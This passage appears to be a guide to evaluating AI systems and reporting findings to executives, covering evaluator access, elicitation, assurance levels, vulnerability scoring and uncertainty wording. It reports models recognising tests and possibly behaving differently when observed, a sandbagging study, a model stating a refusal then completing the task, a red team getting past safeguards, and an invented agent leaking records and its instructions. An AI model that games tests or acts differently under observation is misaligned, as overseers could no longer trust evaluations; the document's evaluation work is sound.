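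Access has widened since, though less than companies promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's November agreements with four outside organisations but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. When assessors get access also matters. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing still holds.

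Time is often the tightest limit. According to a SecureBio disclosure reported by NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to assess Astra before the model's release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, and then received only four. It noted that under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside assessments, at least 20 are often necessary. Even AL1 requires 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside assessors often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

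A short test weakens reassuring findings most. Charnock and colleagues write that assessors with three weeks or less can often identify only obvious weaknesses, and usually lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. But if a model solves a hard problem on the second day and the assessor confirms that the solution is genuine, that finding stands. SecureBio has a useful rule for short tests, which is to disclose the access period and, if it was too short, the likely effect on its judgement of the risk. A list of the questions left unanswered after four days is more useful to an executive than the number of days alone, because the executive can act on it.

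### Elicitation, realism and models that recognise a test

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out its abilities. Much of that effort goes into the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after mistakes. When AISI raised the token budget in one of its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that an assessor should call such a result a lower bound.

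Refusals can also hide a model's ability. In an assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio gave the model tasks from a protein-design workflow with both legitimate and harmful uses. The model refused so often that SecureBio found it difficult to conclude much from the remaining attempts. In some runs the model stated a refusal and then completed part or all of the task, so a stated refusal did not show that the safeguard had worked.

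Elicitation matters just as much when testing a safeguard. AISI's red team found a way past GPT-5.5's protections against hacking requests, then built a custom harness that reused the method on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. Typing one prompt at a time could have supported only a narrower claim about resistance to simpler attacks. OpenAI adds that too large a testing budget can make an attack look more likely or more serious than it is, so testers should match the effort of the attacker the company is worried about.

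Even a well-elicited result may not carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings of a test. The customer-service agent was tested only on prepared English scripts, but its customers will write in other languages, paste in screenshots and repeat the same argument for an hour.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which assessors call "evaluation awareness". Apollo Research tested for deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", by leading GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered almost every question correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its values, against none of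 the comparison samples. The scores are therefore consistent with GPT-5.5 having no tendency to underperform, but also with it having guessed that honest effort was what the testers wanted.

Evaluation awareness most weakens claims about how a model will behave in use. A model that writes a working attack during a test can write one, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, because the model might behave differently if it believed it was unobserved. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that the field is losing the ability to test models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Mallen, who is less pessimistic on one point, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. For the customer-service agent, the assessor could make the dummy records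 look real, since the model could recognise the test if every customer lived at "1 Test Street", and its good behaviour would then prove little.

### Four levels of assurance

The access levels cover only what assessors receive. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose a broader scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence a whole audit can justify.

| Level | What it requires | What a reader can conclude | What could still be wrong |
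|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks; black-box access to several versions; some non-public information; auditors largely trust the company's statements | Standard tests of this system did or did not reveal glaring problems | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access; logs, safety documents and staff interviews; auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests | The company's tests and release decisions happened as described, in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training of models; sophisticated fraud |
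| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuous oversight; white-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | The conclusion is highly likely to be true, even about the company as a whole | Tampering with the monitoring systems; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks that assume the company may be cheating; tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, unannounced visits, several independent teams | The conclusion holds even against a determined attempt to deceive | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware supplies; unknown flaws in cryptographic tools |

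Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and thought AAL-2 achievable by mid-2026. They thought significant investment might make AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

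### Whether a single level helps an executive

It is worth putting the assurance level on the first page of a report because it lets an executive see quickly how much the auditors took on trust. A director who sees "AAL-1" knows that the auditors would probably have missed a deliberate deception, and can ask for more assurance before making an irreversible decision.

But the level describes how confident the auditors are, and an executive could easily mistake it for a grade of the company's safeguards. An AAL-3 audit could conclude that the safeguards are very poor. Confidence can also vary between findings in the same report. The customer-service assessment ran for three days on one product, which is too short even for AAL-1, yet its main finding is close to certain because both the transcripts and the code support it. An executive who discounted that finding because of the low level would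 leave a real fault in place.

A level also gives little information about an audit's scope. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole, and describe four ways to make this mistake. Auditors may examine the best-behaved product and miss a riskier one, test a system whose settings later change, approve components that become unsafe in combination, or find strong security around the public product while the model itself sits on a poorly protected server. Suppose the developer's staff also use an internal version of the customer-service agent to issue refunds. An AAL-2 audit of the public agent could be sound and still give the board no information about the refund version.

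A single assurance level for the whole report can hide the weakest part of the work. Auditors might spend four months on documents and interviews but only four days with the model. If the report says only "moderate assurance", readers may assume that the claims about the model are as well supported as those based on documents and interviews. It is better to give each main conclusion its own level and to state the system it covers, its date and the changes that would make it obsolete. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to list their assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

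### The criticism of 2025 and OpenAI's playbook

In 2025 critics argued that the reports OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published on their models mostly did not support the companies' safety claims. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that the model lacked dangerous biological capabilities without explaining what result would have changed that conclusion. Critics also said that companies did too little to draw out their models' full abilities during testing. When other researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model was still not dangerous, but Meta's tests had been too weak to establish that.

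Reed and colleagues' comparison supports the complaint about missing explanations and shows that quality varied within a single report. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biological test but only 8 of 22 for another. All of this evidence concerns models that are now several generations old, so it applies to reporting in 2025 and not to any current system card.

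OpenAI's May 2026 playbook asks outside assessors for much of what those critics had found missing. It says a report should first identify the kind of claim it makes. To show what a model can do, assessors should use the strongest credible set-up and state the budget. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and choose the harnesses in advance. To show that a safeguard works, they should mount the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could manage. They should also check for reward hacking, refusals, sandbagging, faulty test questions and contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the answers or could look them up.

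This is good advice, but it comes from a company that outsiders assess, and it is addressed to those assessors rather than to the staff who write OpenAI's own reports. In the playbook, OpenAI asks assessors to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable because many users work that way, but assessors should be free to add other set-ups. The playbook explicitly leaves open how to test a model's tendencies, so it offers little help with claims about what a model will do in use. It also sets no minimum access period, and a few months later SecureBio had four days with Astra.

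### Wording for strong, limited and inconclusive results

The following passages are invented and concern the customer-service agent. A strong result needs a direct statement, followed by the evidence and the point at which it stops:

> "A customer can obtain another customer's record from the agent. This happened in 6 of 200 hostile trials on version 4.2.1, and we confirmed in the code that the lookup tool does not check who is asking. We are confident that the fault exists in this version. We cannot tell from these trials how often it will occur in ordinary use."

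For a limited result, the conditions belong beside the conclusion, because an editor may cut a list of caveats at the back:

> "None of 200 hostile trials in English exposed payment-card details. This makes an easy route to those details less likely, but it does not show that they are safe. For attacks like ours, the true exposure rate could still be as high as about 2%. We had three days and did not test long conversations or repeated attempts by the same person."

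An inconclusive result should leave no room for reading it as a pass, and should tell the executive what would settle the question:

> "We do not know whether the agent leaks records in French. We planned 50 trials, but a software fault stopped 41 of them, and the other nine are too few to support a conclusion. We ask that you treat French as untested. We would need two more days of access to finish the trials."

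## Ranking findings for repair

The assessment of the customer-service agent produced more than one finding, and the developer has only one repair team. Three invented findings are waiting for it:

- **F-07:** A customer who quotes another customer's order number can obtain that customer's record. This happened in 6 of 200 hostile trials.
- **F-11:** Over a long chat, a patient customer can steer the agent into revealing part of its standing instructions and misquoting the refund policy.
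- **F-12:** Anyone on the office network with an ordinary staff login can take full control of the server that runs the agent, and of the systems connected to it.

F-12 would do the most damage, but it isn't necessarily the finding the team should repair first. Severity is how bad the harm would be if the problem occurred. Priority is a decision about which findings to repair first, and it can change overnight while severity stays the same, for example if somebody posts the order-number trick on a forum.

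Besides severity, the team has to consider how likely anyone is to try the attack, how much skill it takes, and who can reach the faulty part (every customer for F-07, only staff for F-12). It also matters whether the company can undo the harm, as it can by honouring a misquoted refund but can't once an address has leaked.

The order of repairs also depends on what each one costs and how long it takes. A short repair can be worth doing first even when it is less urgent. Suppose F-12 takes an hour to fix and F-07 takes two days. Fixing F-12 first delays F-07 by an hour, while fixing F-07 first delays F-12 by two days.

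### Three methods from software security

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The scorer answers fixed questions about how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether another person has to take part. Other questions cover damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system and any other systems affected. Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

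A scorer who rates F-07's loss of confidentiality as low, because each successful attack exposes one customer, gives the finding 5.3, which is Medium. Changing only that rating to high raises the score to 7.1, which is High.

These are "base" scores, which leave out whether anyone is attacking and what the flawed system is used for. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification from the non-profit that owns CVSS, assumes the highest severity for both until the user supplies better values. NIST warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk".

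The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days, using data such as whether working attack code is available. It also gives a percentile, which only compares the flaw with other flaws. GitHub (2024) explains that a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile means a 90.534% chance of exploitation, and that 95% of other flaws are less likely to be exploited. An executive who reads the percentile as a probability will be misled.

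According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the version released in June 2026 covers all 318,000-plus flaws in the public catalogue, each of which has a "CVE" number. The new version scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, up from 0.514 for its predecessor. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Empirical Security helped create EPSS and sells support for it, so it has an interest in these results. EPSS can't score F-07, because a fault in one company's own agent has no entry in the catalogue.

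Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. The user answers a few questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* to avoid some of the problems with CVSS. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), built a version into a directive that requires federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer low-risk ones.

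The directive uses four yes-or-no questions. Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities? Can strangers reach the system over a public network? Can attackers reliably automate the attack? Would it give them total control of the software (or all the information on the system), or only part? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for all 16 combinations, condensed here:

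| Publicly reachable? | Automatable? | Not on list, partial impact | Not on list, total impact | On list, partial impact | On list, total impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus investigation |
| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus investigation |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days, plus investigation |

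The top row shows that repair priority can differ greatly from severity. A flaw that would give an attacker total control can wait for the next major upgrade, just as a minor one can, if nobody is known to have exploited it, strangers can't reach it and attackers can't automate the attack.

Agencies using the method must often assess automation and impact themselves because only 45.8% of catalogued flaws have SSVC data, according to VulnCheck, a security firm. The directive's deadlines take effect on December 7, 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, has made matching rules mandatory from the same date. This will affect AI developers that sell hosted services through the programme.

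### Why severity alone ranks badly

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 software flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That equals about 1.4% of the number of flaws published in those six months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The exploited flaws and the published flaws are different groups, since about 30% of the 495 had been public for more than a year. Attackers will also first exploit some of this year's flaws later.

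Even so, the ratio is low enough to show the problem with sorting by severity. Empirical Security points out that fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more can cover more than half of all published flaws. Suppose it covers exactly half, and that this half includes every flaw known to have been exploited. Fewer than 3 in every 100 repairs would then fix one of those exploited flaws. The rest would take up the same engineers' time, and the score would give little help in choosing between repairs.

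The surge in flaws found by AI hasn't changed this so far. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. However, all these figures cover catalogued software flaws, including flaws in the software around AI models. They don't measure how often people exploit weaknesses in a model's behaviour. There is reason to expect a higher rate for some of those weaknesses, because an attack on an agent is often just a message in ordinary English.

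### Scoring schemes made for AI

*CORTEX* (2025), an academic proposal for sorting AI systems into risk tiers, criticises CVSS for having no way to include risk factors specific to AI. Several groups have tried to fill this gap, but their schemes measure different things.

The most detailed is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026. It starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to ten features of the agent, including how freely it acts, which tools it controls, how unpredictable it is, and whether it keeps memories between sessions. Each feature gets 0, 0.5 or 1, and the calculation is:

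uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of features / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak protections to 0.67 for strong ones.

For F-07, the customer-service agent might get a full point each for taking instructions in ordinary language and for being unpredictable. It might get half a point each for autonomy, use of context, opacity and memory, and nothing for the other four, since its lookup tool can only read records. The sum is 4, so the uplift is 4.7 × 0.4 × 0.97 = 1.8, and the score rises from 5.3 to 7.1. If the developer persuades the scorer that its protections partly work (a factor of 0.83), the score drops to 5.9.

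OWASP tells users to treat scores within the same band as equal and never to average them, because the scores rank findings but don't measure the distance between them. The advice is sound, but following it can leave many findings tied for first place. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, spread over all four bands. After the uplift, seven are Critical, and so tied, and three are High. The examples all assume weak or absent protections, so real results may be more spread out, but a developer should check this on its own findings before relying on the scheme.

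The list of features may be more useful than the score. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, such as by removing tools or requiring human approval, because patching the underlying flaw will not reduce the risk much. OWASP is also developing an SSVC-style decision tree to use alongside the scores.

Other schemes cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes how the security group 0DIN scores them. 0DIN's software rates how much prohibited content the model produced on a topic such as chemical weapons, from 0 to 100, and combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 10. Because this measures the content produced, it would give F-07 no meaningful score. Anthropic has also proposed a severity framework for jailbreaks, developed with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme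 for securing software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* dates the proposal to June 30, 2026, and Anthropic calls it an early draft.

An "8 out of 10" means little unless the report names the scheme and its version, because an 8 from 0DIN has almost nothing in common with an 8 from OWASP.

### The coloured grid and Cox's criticism

Many companies rank risks on a grid instead, with likelihood on one side, impact on the other and a colour in each cell. Here is a typical small one, with invented limits for a single year:

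| Likelihood | Impact under $100,000 | $100,000 to $1 million | Over $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60% | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 20% to 60% | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Under 20% | Green | Green | Yellow |

Suppose one risk has a 65% chance of costing $120,000. It is red, and its expected loss (the probability multiplied by the cost) is $78,000. Another risk has a 15% chance of costing $10 million. It is yellow, and its expected loss is $1.5 million. A team that works through the red cells first will address the first risk before the second, even though the second has an expected loss about 19 times as large.

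Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that this problem is general. Combinations of likelihood and impact with the same expected loss lie on a curve, but the cells are rectangles, so each cell mixes larger and smaller risks. Adding a column for losses above $5 million would fix the case above, and narrower bands would shrink the errors elsewhere without removing them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) includes one of Cox's examples, in which a grid based on a US military standard reverses the order of two fuel-leak hazards. Cox warned that grids do worst when frequent problems are mild and rare ones are severe, and that they can then lead to worse decisions than picking at random.

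Cox also worked out the conditions a grid must meet for every red risk to be larger than every green one. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the theorem for non-mathematicians. On a grid that meets these conditions, no cell in the lowest likelihood band can be red. That band starts at zero, so every cell in it includes outcomes so improbable that their expected loss is close to zero, and a red cell there would rank them above larger green risks. This is awkward for AI safety, because a catastrophe that everyone considers very unlikely can never be red.

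The grid's defenders mostly accept the mathematics. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, argues that grids keep a workshop on track, make its decisions somewhat more consistent and start discussions that can be more useful than the rating itself. Talbot also objects that critics study the grid without the information people put into it, much like studying a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory without looking at how people use the drug.

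This argument is a good reason to hold the workshop but a weaker reason to use the colours. If participants have estimates for the two risks above, they can rank them correctly without a grid. If they have no estimates, the colours can help them discuss the risks, but nobody should sort a repair list by colour afterwards.

### What is different about AI failures

An attacker who knows the method can often exploit a conventional software flaw every time, but the customer-service agent leaks in some conversations and refuses in others, so it has a failure rate. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel recommend that reports of such flaws include how often relevant prompts produce the bad output.

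Attackers can also try more than once. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At a 3% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 46% over 20 attempts (1 − 0.97^20) and passes 50% at 23 attempts. The 95% interval for the 3% estimate is 1.4% to 6.4%, so the chance over 20 attempts could be from about 24% to 73%.

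SSVC's definition of "partial" impact can mislead scorers because it includes a flaw that gives an attacker a low random chance of total control. If the chance is 0.1% per attempt, a script that makes 5,000 attempts has more than a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. For an attack that can be automated, the scorer should estimate the chance over a realistic number of attempts before calling it low.

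Attempts are often not independent, and assuming they are can make the estimated chance of success too high or too low. If 3% of attack scripts work every time and the rest never work, an attacker who repeats one randomly chosen script 20 times still has only a 3% chance of success. Repetition also doesn't help if the agent's settings make it give the same answer to the same message. Attempts within one conversation affect each other too, since an agent that has just refused may be more likely to refuse again, or may eventually comply.

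Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts. An attacker who discovers that order numbers help would raise their success rate from 3% to about 16% per attempt, which gives them a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Limits on use can reduce the danger. If the developer blocks an account after five suspicious messages, an attacker with a 3% success rate per attempt has only a 14% chance of succeeding, unless they open more accounts. The assessor can replace some of this guesswork by giving several testers 20 attempts each and counting how many obtain a record.

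Another difference is that one cause can produce many findings. All six leaks in the example came through the same lookup tool. Filed separately, they would have crowded out other findings on the list, and somebody might have closed them one at a time by blocking six phrases. It is better to group findings by cause and rank each cause by the total harm it could do. Longpre and Appel note that flaws often transfer between similar AI systems. The developer should therefore also ask which of its other products use the same tool or model, because each one adds to the exposure.

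Repairs also vary much more in time and certainty. An engineer can add an identity check to the lookup tool in two days, and the check will work whatever the model outputs. For F-11, the developer can rewrite the agent's instructions or add a filter, but if those fail it may have to retrain the model, which could take weeks and change behaviour unrelated to the finding. When a repair is slow, the developer needs to decide on temporary restrictions separately and earlier. It could, for example, have the agent link to the written refund policy instead of describing it.

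### Three findings under two methods

The table below ranks the findings by CVSS score and by the deadlines in CISA's directive. The directive binds only federal agencies, but CISA recommends its approach to other organisations.

| Finding | CVSS score | Order by CVSS | Answers for the decision table | Deadline | Order by deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-12, control of the server | 9.4, Critical | 1 | Not on list, not public, not automatable, total | Next major upgrade | 3 |
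| F-07, leaked records | 5.3, Medium | 2 | Not on list, public, automatable, partial | 14 days | 1 |
| F-11, misquoted policy | 2.1, Low | 3 | Not on list, public, not automatable, partial | 60 days | 2 |

F-12 falls from first place to last because an attacker would need access to the office network and a staff login. F-07 rises because any customer can reach the agent, and a simple script could open conversations and try order numbers all night.

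The decision table correctly ranks F-07 above F-12, but it gives F-12 too little urgency. Staff logins do get stolen, and the table leaves out the effort a repair takes. CISA designed the table for agencies with far more flaws than they can fix at once, while this developer has three. If fixing F-12 really takes an hour, the team should do it the same day. A sensible order would be to switch off the agent's record lookups, fix F-12, add the identity check for F-07, and then start on F-11.

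The question about known exploitation also needs adapting. CISA's list contains only catalogued flaws, so the answer for a private finding about one company's agent will always be "no", even if someone is exploiting it. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* encourages organisations to build their own trees but advises against changing the existing questions and definitions. The developer should therefore add a new question, such as "Do our logs show that anyone has done this?" For F-07, someone would have to search past conversations for lookups of records that did not belong to the customer. If the search finds any, the developer could treat the finding like a listed one, which would cut the deadline from 14 days to 3.

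### When a threshold should override the ranking

Ranking findings by likelihood times harm requires an estimate of likelihood, and nobody has a reliable one for rare catastrophes. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million attempts, an assessor would need about 3 million independent trials without a single failure. An assessor with 200 trials can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million. If the failure would cause $10 billion in harm, the expected loss per attempt is $10 million at the higher rate and $10,000 at the lower one, so the finding's rank would depend on a guess.

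The developer should set a stop threshold when the harm would be very large or irreversible and there is no tested safeguard to contain it during repair. A stop threshold is a condition that halts deployment whatever the finding's score. The developer has to set it before the test, because afterwards everyone involved will know what a stop would disrupt and whose launch it would delay, which could influence the decision.

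A score is a poor trigger for deciding whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it. An observable event leaves less room for argument. OWASP suggests that AIVSS scores can inform these decisions, but F-07 scored 7.1 or 5.9 depending on one judgement about the protections. If the threshold were 7.0, people would argue about the mitigation factor.

Thresholds also have drawbacks. Stopping a service can hurt those who depend on it, and people will soon stop taking a threshold seriously if false alarms keep triggering it. The developer can limit both problems by stopping only the dangerous function, and by deciding beforehand who may restart it and on what evidence.

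For the customer-service agent, the threshold might be to switch off record lookups if one person could obtain the records of more than ten other customers in a day, or could change anyone else's account. F-07 probably crosses it. If order numbers run in sequence, an attacker can generate as many as they like, and 100 attempts a day at a 16% success rate would yield about 16 records. The developer still needs to confirm that rate in new trials, but it should switch the lookups off first, because it can switch them back on later and can't take back a leaked address.

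## Presenting findings to executives and boards

The engineers now know which repairs to make first, but an executive has to decide whether to switch off the customer-service agent's record lookups. The executive will probably have to decide the same day, after reading about a page. The board may get an even shorter version a week later. The first page therefore has to contain enough for a decision and let anyone who doubts its claims trace them to the evidence.

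### What belongs on the first page

A reader with no technical training should learn six things from the first page. The table shows the source of support for each one, using F-07, the leaked customer records, as the example.

| What the reader needs to know | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|
| What the assessor found | "Finding" and "Condition" in the evidence entry |
| How sure the assessor is | The interval, the grader checks and the part of the cause that the code confirms |
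| What could happen | "Effect" in the evidence entry, plus who can reach the fault and whether the company can undo the harm |
| What decision is needed | The repair options and any stop threshold |
| By when | The ranking, or the stop threshold if the finding crosses it |
| What remains unknown | "Limits" and the part of the cause marked "not established" |

Assessors should describe a finding as an event the reader can picture, such as one customer reading another's address. An executive may not realise that "authorisation weakness in the lookup tool" means the same thing.

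Each confidence rating needs to apply to a specific claim and include a reason. For F-07, a single "high confidence" at the top of the page would be justified for the claim that the fault exists, but it would overstate the certainty about how often an attack will work.

Executives and board members need to know who would suffer the possible harm, who could cause it, and whether the company could remedy it. A coloured cell in a risk grid combines these answers into one rating, so they can't see each one separately.

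The evidence entry has no row for the decision or the deadline. The assessor knows what the fault is but not how a week without record lookups would affect the company, so the options have to come partly from the engineers and the managers who run the product. It helps to start this conversation before the test. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) passes on advice from INESIA, the French national institute for AI evaluation, to settle first what decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. If the assessor had asked in October what kind of leak would make the company switch off lookups, they could have named a decision on the first page in November.

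A deadline also needs a reason. Telling an executive that a repair is needed "today, because any customer can already reach the fault" lets them judge whether Monday would do, whereas just calling the repair "urgent" doesn't.

The unknowns should be limited to those that could change the decision, each listed with the work needed to resolve it. For F-07, the most important unknown is whether anyone has already used the trick on real customers. Engineers will be interested in why the agent refused in 31 trials and leaked in six, but that question can stay in the evidence entry because the repair works either way.

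When an assessment produces several findings, the one that needs a decision should get the most space on the page. F-12 and F-11 can each have one line below F-07. Every statement should include its finding's number.

### What evaluators agree on, and one attempt at two views

Government AI institutes partly agree on how to write for non-specialists. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, summarises discussions in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025. They agreed that non-specialists should be able to understand the key elements of a report, but that the report should still include the technical detail. They also agreed that assessors should describe each evaluation separately, including what it is and how much elicitation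 went into it.

Reporting each finding separately would matter even in the small customer-service assessment, which confirmed a leak of customer records, gave some reassurance about payment-card details and produced no usable result in French. A combined verdict such as "one issue found across three areas" would imply that the untested French version had passed.

NIST called the consensus "preliminary", and the members did not agree on how flexible report templates should be. The people who reached it also write and commission evaluations themselves. AISI's summary includes no test of whether a non-specialist understood a report written this way.

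Evaluation Cards, the software that traces published test scores to their sources, shows the same records in a default summary view and an optional research view. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a result's test settings are missing. The research view lists the missing settings by name, while the summary view shows "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." When scores disagree, the research view shows the size of the gap and the settings that differ, and the summary view gives a caveat in plain language. Each test also has a short note with three fixed headings: what it measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

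Using one set of records for both views is a good idea because nobody has to rewrite the findings for lay readers and risk changing them. But the summary view can still omit essential information, because it reduces the scoring details to one sentence, such as "Higher scores rank higher." For a test of hacking ability, an executive also needs to know that a higher score may mean greater risk.

The design draws on interviews with 12 people (technical evaluators, AI engineers and policy specialists) at nine organisations. All the policy interviewees wanted clear takeaways because policymakers have little time for technical material. Some praised the result, and one called the time it saved "huge". Ghosh and colleagues have not yet done the systematic usability study they plan, so there is no evidence yet that lay readers draw more accurate conclusions from the summary view.

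### How people read "likely" and "unlikely"

Psychologists have tested one part of the first page, the wording of uncertainty, on thousands of people. Most of the relevant work concerns the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines its terms for likelihood as ranges of probability. "Very likely" means above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

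Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested whether readers understand the words this way. They had 223 paid volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, four of them altered to balance the terms. For each sentence, participants used a slider to mark the probability they thought the panel intended, then the lowest and highest values it might have meant.

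One group saw only the words, and a second could open the panel's table of definitions with a click. A third group saw the panel's official numerical range beside the word in every sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

When the sentences had no numbers, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the panel's definitions, compared with 41% when numbers were added. A quarter of participants read "very likely" as less than 70%. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33% without numbers and 17% with them, so even readers who were given the numbers tended to guess too high. The wording of the sentences may partly explain this, since one said it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would "not continue" to become more frequent.

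Even with the table of definitions, only 13.5% of participants' ranges for the four main terms lay entirely within the panel's definitions, compared with 6.1% without it. An assessor who defines "likely" in an appendix should expect most readers to keep using their own definition.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later, larger survey, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Researchers randomly assigned people to read eight sentences either with the table of definitions or with the numerical range beside each term. In every sample, people interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting the range in the sentence reduced this error and made interpretations more similar across languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, it also doubled the rate of correct readings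 for the most extreme terms.

Even so, only about 40% of people who saw the numbers gave percentages that matched the definitions, as Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. Budescu told them that some participants' own beliefs about the climate may have influenced their answers, although the researchers had asked only what the authors meant.

Definitions also match readers' interpretations more often when they follow ordinary usage. Researchers used an American sample's answers to define the four terms, then tested those definitions on Australian and British readers. About 40% of readings matched, compared with 26% for the panel's official definitions. An assessor who invents a scale in which "very likely" starts at 95% is probably making misreading more common.

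If directors read these phrases as these participants did, a board told that a leak is "very likely" will underestimate the chance, and a board told that a catastrophe is "very unlikely" will overestimate it. The remedy is to print the number beside the word every time. Budescu and colleagues also recommend defining the event precisely, because readers who disagree about what counts as a "large" change will also disagree about how likely it is. For example, "someone who tries 20 times is likely to get at least one record" defines the event more precisely than "a leak is likely."

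None of these studies tested executives. The Illinois participants had an average age of 30 and 60% were students, while the later survey tested the general public. All participants read isolated sentences about the climate and made no decision based on them. An executive knows the product and can ask the assessor questions, but may have a bonus that depends on the launch. The studies therefore can't show how many directors would misread a report, or whether numbers would lead them to better decisions. They do support putting numbers beside words as a default, because it takes almost no effort and helped in every sample.

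### The Columbia slide

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Sixteen days later, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. While Columbia was still in orbit, a team of engineers estimated the damage and briefed NASA staff using slides from Boeing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) reprinted one of the slides in its August 2003 report, with an analysis by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information.

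The slide's title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A busy manager would probably have taken this to mean that the real damage would be milder than the estimate. Tufte points out that "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, not to the predicted damage. Below the title, indents and bullet points divided 11 short sentences into six levels of importance.

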